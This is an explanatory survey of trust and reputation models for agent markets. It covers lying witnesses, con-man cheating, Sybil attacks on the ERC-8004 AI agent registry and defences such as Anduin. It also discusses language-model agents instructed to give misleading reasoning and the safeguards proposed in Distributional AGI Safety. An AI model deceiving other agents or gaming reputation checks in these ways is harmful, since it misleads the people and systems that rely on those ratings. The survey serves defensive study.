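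In Huynh's thesis on FIRE, the evaluator rates a witness after dealing with the target itself. If their ratings of the target differ by less than a set tolerance, the witness gets a credibility rating of 1 minus the difference. Otherwise it gets −1. With a tolerance of 0.5, a witness that reported 0.6 gets 0.7 if the evaluator's own rating is 0.3, and −1 if the evaluator's rating is −0.2. The tolerance allows for honest disagreement, but the designer has to guess how far honest agents will disagree. FIRE then computes credibility with the same formula it uses for direct trust, so recent reports count for more. A witness that starts lying therefore loses credibility sooner than it would in TRAVOS.

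Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proposed giving witnesses a reason to report honestly instead of filtering their reports. In their 2003 scheme, special broker agents buy reports and pay for one only if it matches the next report about the same target from another agent. A witness that expects others to be honest does best by reporting what it saw, because that is the best available guide to what they will see. But witnesses that agree to tell the same lie are also paid, because their reports match.

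### The most harmful way to lie

A witness can defeat a scoring system through camouflage, which means reporting honestly until the evaluator trusts it and then starting to lie. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, asked whether camouflage is the most harmful attack a dishonest witness can make. They treated an attack as more harmful the less information a series of good-or-bad reports gives about what the witness really observed.

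The answer depends on whether the user can later tell if a report was true. A user who can't learns nothing about a witness from its past reports, so an attacker gains nothing by being honest at first. When at most half of the witnesses are honest, attackers can make the reports completely useless to this user by telling the truth just often enough that any given report is as likely to be false as true. If 20% of witnesses are honest, the attackers have to tell the truth 37.5% of the time.

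If a user can always tell afterwards whether a report was true, attackers can make $n$ reports from a witness useless only when at most $1/2^n$ of witnesses are honest. For five reports, that is one honest witness to 31 attackers. In numerical tests with two and five reports, Wang, Muller and colleagues found the same limits for users whose hindsight was imperfect but better than chance.

Suppose a quarter of the witnesses are honest and each witness gives five reports. With no attackers, the five reports would carry five bits of information. Under the paper's formulas, a user with perfect hindsight still gets about 4.2 bits if the attackers use camouflage, but only about 0.5 bits under the most harmful attack, in which attackers lie more often than not from the first report but tell the truth often enough to be hard to distinguish from honest witnesses.

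This result shows how much an ideal user could learn if they knew the attackers' strategy, including when they will switch to lying. A real evaluator doesn't know this. TRAVOS would keep trusting a camouflaged witness for some time after the switch, so camouflage can harm it much more than these figures suggest. More encouragingly, the result also shows that reports from a mostly dishonest crowd can still contain useful information, which a better formula might extract. The simplest case is a witness that always reports the opposite of what it saw. TRAVOS learns to ignore it, although an evaluator could reverse its reports.

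### Reports between language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, use several of these defences in RAPS, a system in which language-model agents work together on a task. Each agent has a "watchdog", a language model that checks the messages it receives from other agents. The watchdog keeps separate beta records of how well another agent works and how well it reports on others, and old evidence fades. It accepts a witness's report if it trusts the witness enough or if the report passes a deviation test. For this test, it divides the gap between the report and its own current estimate by their combined standard deviation. An accepted report counts for only a fraction of its stated evidence. (The paper counts a failed test as 1, so its printed rule, which requires a score above a threshold, would admit the worst reporters.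 The inequality is presumably reversed.)

The test uses the agent's own estimate, so a majority of liars cannot defeat it as easily as they can defeat the beta system's filter. But it gives little protection to an agent with no evidence. Such an agent starts from an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.289, so the test result can never exceed about 1.73, and every lie passes if the limit is 2. An agent will also accept any report from a witness it already trusts, whatever the test result.

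On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a team of two truthful and three adversarial agents scored 83.0% with the reputation layer and 33.3% without it. This large difference doesn't show how much the witness filter contributes, because Li and colleagues removed the whole layer, including the watchdog's own checks. They had also told the adversarial agents to give misleading reasoning about the questions, rather than false reports about other agents.

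Language models may also distort reputations without intent to deceive. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that systems in which language models combine reports give too much weight to praise. They recommend rewarding agents for negative reports and say that no reputation system in use is adequate.

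Their source for the bias is *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini gossiped about one another. In one scenario, the agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. A text classifier rated the tone of about 90% of their gossip as positive. But about 85% of the agents were taking part by the end, so much of the praise may have been deserved. Some agents also started with instructions to put the common good first, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises the study for relying on such altruists.

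Ren and colleagues found that the agents mostly passed on praise. They did not test the Australian framework's claim that agents who hear both praise and criticism give the praise too much weight. To test that, an experimenter would have to give agents equally strong good and bad reports about a target whose true record is known. Gossip made little difference in the study, where removing it lowered participation in the energy-saving scenario only from 85% to 81%.

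## Planned cheating, disposable identities and markets of AI agents

All the models described so far assume that a target's past conduct predicts its future conduct and that an identity stays with its owner. A dishonest target can exploit both assumptions, even when every witness tells the truth.

### Cheating on a schedule

Salehi-Abari and White's *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (2009) introduced the con-man attack, in which an agent keeps rebuilding trust so that it can cheat again. Their follow-up, *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), calculated how many good deals the agent needs after each fraud to return to a given trust value.

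| Model | Scale | Good deals to return to 0.8 | Good deals to return to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGreT | −1 to 1 | at most 9 | at most 19 |
| FIRE, λ = 8 | −1 to 1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Beta | 0 to 1 | 4 | 9 |

These numbers do not grow as the target commits more frauds, so it can repeat the cycle indefinitely. ReGreT looks stricter than the beta system only because ReGreT's scale starts at −1. A ReGreT value of 0.8 corresponds to 0.9 on the beta scale, and the beta system also requires nine good deals to return to 0.9.

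FIRE is more lenient because it gives older deals less weight. A shorter memory (smaller λ) makes this worse, since trust recovers after fewer good deals. With λ = 4, one fraud cuts the trust value from 0.8 to about 0.40, but 4.4 good deals restore it. With λ = 32, the fraud cuts it only to 0.74, but recovery takes 7.8 good deals.

The beta score is accurate for this target, since a score of 0.8 means that about one deal in five will go badly, and one in five does. If a buyer gains $3 from each honest $10 deal and loses $10 in each fraud, it is still $2 ahead after four honest deals and one fraud.

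A buyer that deals whenever the score reaches 0.8 is exposed, because the target cheats exactly at that point. The risk of fraud in that deal is 100%, not 20%. The target can also save its fraud for a large order. If the fifth deal is worth $500, the buyer loses $488 per cycle. Weighting deals by value, which the beta system allows, would force the target to complete $2,000 of honest business before its score recovered, but the buyer would already have lost the $500.

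Salehi-Abari and White's simulations show that the con man's trust score recovers, but not how much a careful buyer would lose. Their simulated victim copied the con man's last move and never used the trust score to decide whether to deal. A buyer that refused to deal when the score was below 0.8 would suffer one fraud and then stop dealing with the con man, unless the con man rebuilt its reputation with other buyers.

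Their remedy, AER, makes each recovery slower than the last. It extends an earlier model by Yu and Singh, in which a good deal closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the trust value and 1, and a fraud widens the gap. If the trust value is high, the fraud divides the gap by $1-|\beta|$. In AER, the $i$-th fraud also changes both parameters:

$$\alpha_i=\alpha_{i-1}(1-|\beta_{i-1}|),\qquad |\beta_i|=|\beta_{i-1}|+\gamma(1-|\beta_{i-1}|).$$

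With starting values of $\alpha=0.1$, $|\beta|=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.1$, recovery takes about 4 good deals after the first fraud, then 7, 14, 29 and 65.

AER treats an honest failure the same as a fraud, and good deals never restore the two parameters. Under these settings, if an honest provider fails in every twentieth deal, its eighth failure, at deal 160, cuts its trust value from 0.82 to 0.47. It would then need about 1,100 good deals in a row to return to 0.8, so AER in effect shuts it out. AER is also slow to react to a first fraud after a long honest record. After 50 good deals, a fraud lowers the trust value only from 0.995 to 0.993.

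After its fourth fraud, a con man does better to open a new account than to rebuild its reputation. Recovery would take 29 good deals, while a newcomer that starts at 0 needs only 16 to reach 0.8.

### New accounts, and many at once

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, an AAMAS paper, tested whether strategic sellers could make more money than honest ones. They discuss five weaknesses that such sellers can exploit:

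- **Reputation lag:** buyers discover a fraud only when the goods fail to arrive, and the seller keeps cheating until then.
- **Value imbalance:** the seller is honest about cheap goods and cheats on expensive ones.
- **Re-entry:** the seller drops a bad reputation by opening a new account.
- **Exit:** a seller that is about to leave the market cheats freely because it no longer needs its reputation.
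- **Proliferation:** the seller offers the same goods through many accounts, so a buyer choosing among equally rated offers will probably pick one of them.

The simulated market had 100 buyers and three types of sellers, with 250 of each: honest, cheating at random half the time, and strategic. Buyers learned the outcome of a purchase after 14 days and always reported it truthfully to all other buyers. Kerr and Cohen tested the beta system, TRAVOS, the referral-based model of Yu and Singh, and a model by Tran and Cohen in which buyers learn only from their own purchases. They also tested their own Basic Trunits, in which a market operator makes sellers put up units of trust for each sale and takes the units away if they cheat.

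The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's profit, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. The last column shows what strategic sellers earned when they used separate accounts to carry out all the tested attacks except proliferation at the same time.

| System | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry | Proliferation | Combined |
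|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 146 | 5,573 | 332 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 59 | 126 | 229 | 307 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 225 | 310 | 318 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 200 | 263 | 492 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 35 | 292 | 521 | 578 |

Four of the five systems made random cheating less profitable than honesty, but none did the same for re-entry or proliferation. The combined attack worked against every system even when the sellers did not know which one was in use, and an attack that failed left them with only an idle account.

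These figures depend on the profit margin. A cheat keeps the whole price, while an honest seller in this market keeps only 25% of it, so cheating is more profitable once a cheat sells more than a quarter as much as an honest seller. Under the beta system, sellers using re-entry sold 57% as much as honest sellers and earned 229% as much profit. With a margin of 50%, the same sales would still have earned them 114% as much. A third of all sellers used the attack in each test, which is harsh, though Kerr and Cohen argue that profitable cheating would attract that many.

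Re-entry worked so well partly because the cheats, who never intended to deliver anything, could advertise every product, including ones they couldn't make. Their offers crowded out those of honest sellers. TRAVOS did worse than the beta system in all these attacks because it initially gave little weight to reports from unfamiliar witnesses, and here all the witnesses were honest. Once a TRAVOS buyer had enough experience with a seller, it also ignored other buyers' warnings. Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because it ties each penalty to the value of the sale, but it gave every new account some free units.

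Giving newcomers the lowest possible score would remove the benefit of re-entering under a new identity, but honest newcomers would then struggle to find a first customer. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) reviews other remedies. An organisation could issue each agent a single permanent identity, if the agents can agree on which organisation to trust. An entry fee discourages cheats from returning, but a high fee also keeps out honest agents.

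Other remedies address the Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities at once, for example to rate itself or to sign its own certified references. Some use a social network of people who know one another, since a cheat can create many accounts but few real relationships. This may not help in an open system, where the agents' owners may be strangers. Others use formulas that provably resist fake identities, but only if the evaluator computes reputation in a particular way.

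### A public registry of AI agents

Since January 2026, AI agents have had a public reputation registry based on ERC-8004, a standard for registries on public blockchains. Anyone can list an agent and rate other people's agents. The contract prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another wallet.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every agent registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registrations, but only 3% to 15% of the agents on each chain had a valid file that listed at least one service. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

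| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. This suggests common control but does not prove it, since a platform that pays its users' first fees would leave the same trace. The largest groups behaved like automated campaigns, giving one agent after another the same scores and labels. Among agents that still had valid ratings after the flagged reviewers' ratings were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

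An agent's score is easy to manipulate because the registry's summary function takes a plain average and the contract hardly limits the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0. Even if every rating had to lie between 0 and 100, one perfect score would lift the median agent above 90. Little money was at stake, as the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments.

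The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and tells users to choose reviewers they trust. It relies on others to build services that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that none existed yet. The older models would help only partly. An evaluator using subjective logic would learn nothing from reviewers it had no opinion of. TRAVOS gives unknown witnesses a little weight, so ten of them reporting long, perfect records for a stranger would raise its trust value from 0.5 to about 0.7.

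By the end of November 2026, the registry had grown to about 2.36 million registrations across Ethereum-compatible blockchains, according to the live count on ASPERN's *rating changes* page, which a data company runs. By the same count, ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer that pays whichever agent has a high score can lose any amount, because the score does not limit the money at risk. It instead proposes trust networks in which honest agents decide how much capacity to extend to others. An attacker can create as many identities as it likes without increasing the capacity that honest agents have extended to it.

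### Ratings from payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to payments that agents have already made. They work at Circle, a payments company, and their data come from x402, a protocol through which software pays for online services. The data cover 66.1 million payments over 157 days, worth only $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent.

Anduin rates a provider for a particular buyer, starting from the providers that the buyer already pays. Suppose the buyer has paid a data service $4. Another customer has paid the same data service $8 and a translation service $8. These three payments form a path from the buyer to the translation service, and in the simplest version the path's value is its smallest payment, $4. If there are several paths, the rating is the largest total flow they can carry.

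An attacker can create a thousand fake customers and have them pay its own fake provider, at no cost beyond transaction fees. But no path of payments connects the buyer to those customers until they also pay a provider that the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake provider's rating can never exceed the amount the attacker has paid to the buyer's existing providers, however many identities it creates. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of those existing providers and that no honest customer has paid the fake one.

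Anduin's ratings were tested on 813 buyers, each of whom paid an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after the ratings were calculated. The best version of Anduin ranked that provider first for about 23% of the buyers. Ranking providers by their number of customers did so for 3.7%. Collaborative filtering, which counts how many of a provider's customers share a provider with the buyer, also reached 23%, but an attacker could manipulate it to reach first place for all 813 buyers for $358. Reaching first place for all of them under Anduin would cost $8,259, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent.

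The protection is weaker against more modest attacks. Getting into every buyer's top 25 would cost $554 under Anduin and $50 under collaborative filtering. Reaching first place for the biggest spender alone would cost $291, only 2.3% of what that buyer had spent.

Anduin also has a more basic limitation, which is that it predicts which provider a buyer will pay next, but not whether the buyer will be satisfied. It has no way to record a bad outcome, so a payment to a fraudulent provider raises that provider's rating for similar buyers. Anduin therefore offers no defence against a con man with real customers, and once honest buyers have paid a fraudulent provider, the proof no longer applies. New buyers have no payments to start from, and a new provider has no rating until another customer of the buyer's existing providers pays it.

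### When the agent behind the name changes

Re-entry lets an agent escape a bad record, but a good record can also stay with a name after the agent behind it changes. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings belong to the token, so a cheat could buy a well-rated identity instead of earning one. Xiong and colleagues found thousands of transfers, but the cases they describe were mostly platforms handing new identities to their users. An owner can also replace the file that describes the agent's services and keep the ratings.

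Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that earlier reputation systems assumed fairly stable identities and did not deal with agents whose code changes. They propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity on a blockchain, so that others can check all three. This would reveal a change of code, but an evaluator would still have to decide how much of the old record applies to the new version. Many agents also call a language model run by another company, which can update the model without changing the agent's own code.

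Recency weights help a little. With a half-life of five deals, FIRE gives three quarters of the weight to new behaviour after ten deals, but the customers in those ten deals bear the risk. Wiping the record at every update would be safer for customers but would discourage honest developers from improving their agents. One compromise would treat the versions of an agent as a group in ReGreT's sense, so that a new version inherits its predecessors' reputation until it has a record of its own.

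### What AI safety researchers ask of reputation

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping AI agents in a controlled market, with reputation as one of many safeguards. It argues that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a network of narrower agents that trade and delegate tasks. It calls for a reputation system that resists Sybil attacks and manipulation, and a market that quickly blocks agents that breach trust. The paper cites Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's review of trust models but does not choose a formula.

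Several of their other rules would compensate for weaknesses of reputation. Every agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would make re-entry and Sybil attacks much harder, though an owner could still set up several companies. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A deposit larger than the possible gain can deter a single large fraud or a fraud before exit, which a good record fails to predict.

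A market in which a central authority decided who may enter would no longer be an open multi-agent system in the sense of the AAMAS models. Nobody has that power on the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that technical standards for agent credentials exist but no widely trusted organisation issues them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

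Reid and colleagues require reputation systems in open environments to resist Sybil attacks and to offer the rewards for negative reports mentioned earlier. In August 2026 they judged that no deployed system met either requirement, and that meeting both would take an agreement between platforms that no single operator could bring about. Anduin, which appeared in November, partly meets the first requirement for buyers with a payment history, but it collects no negative reports.
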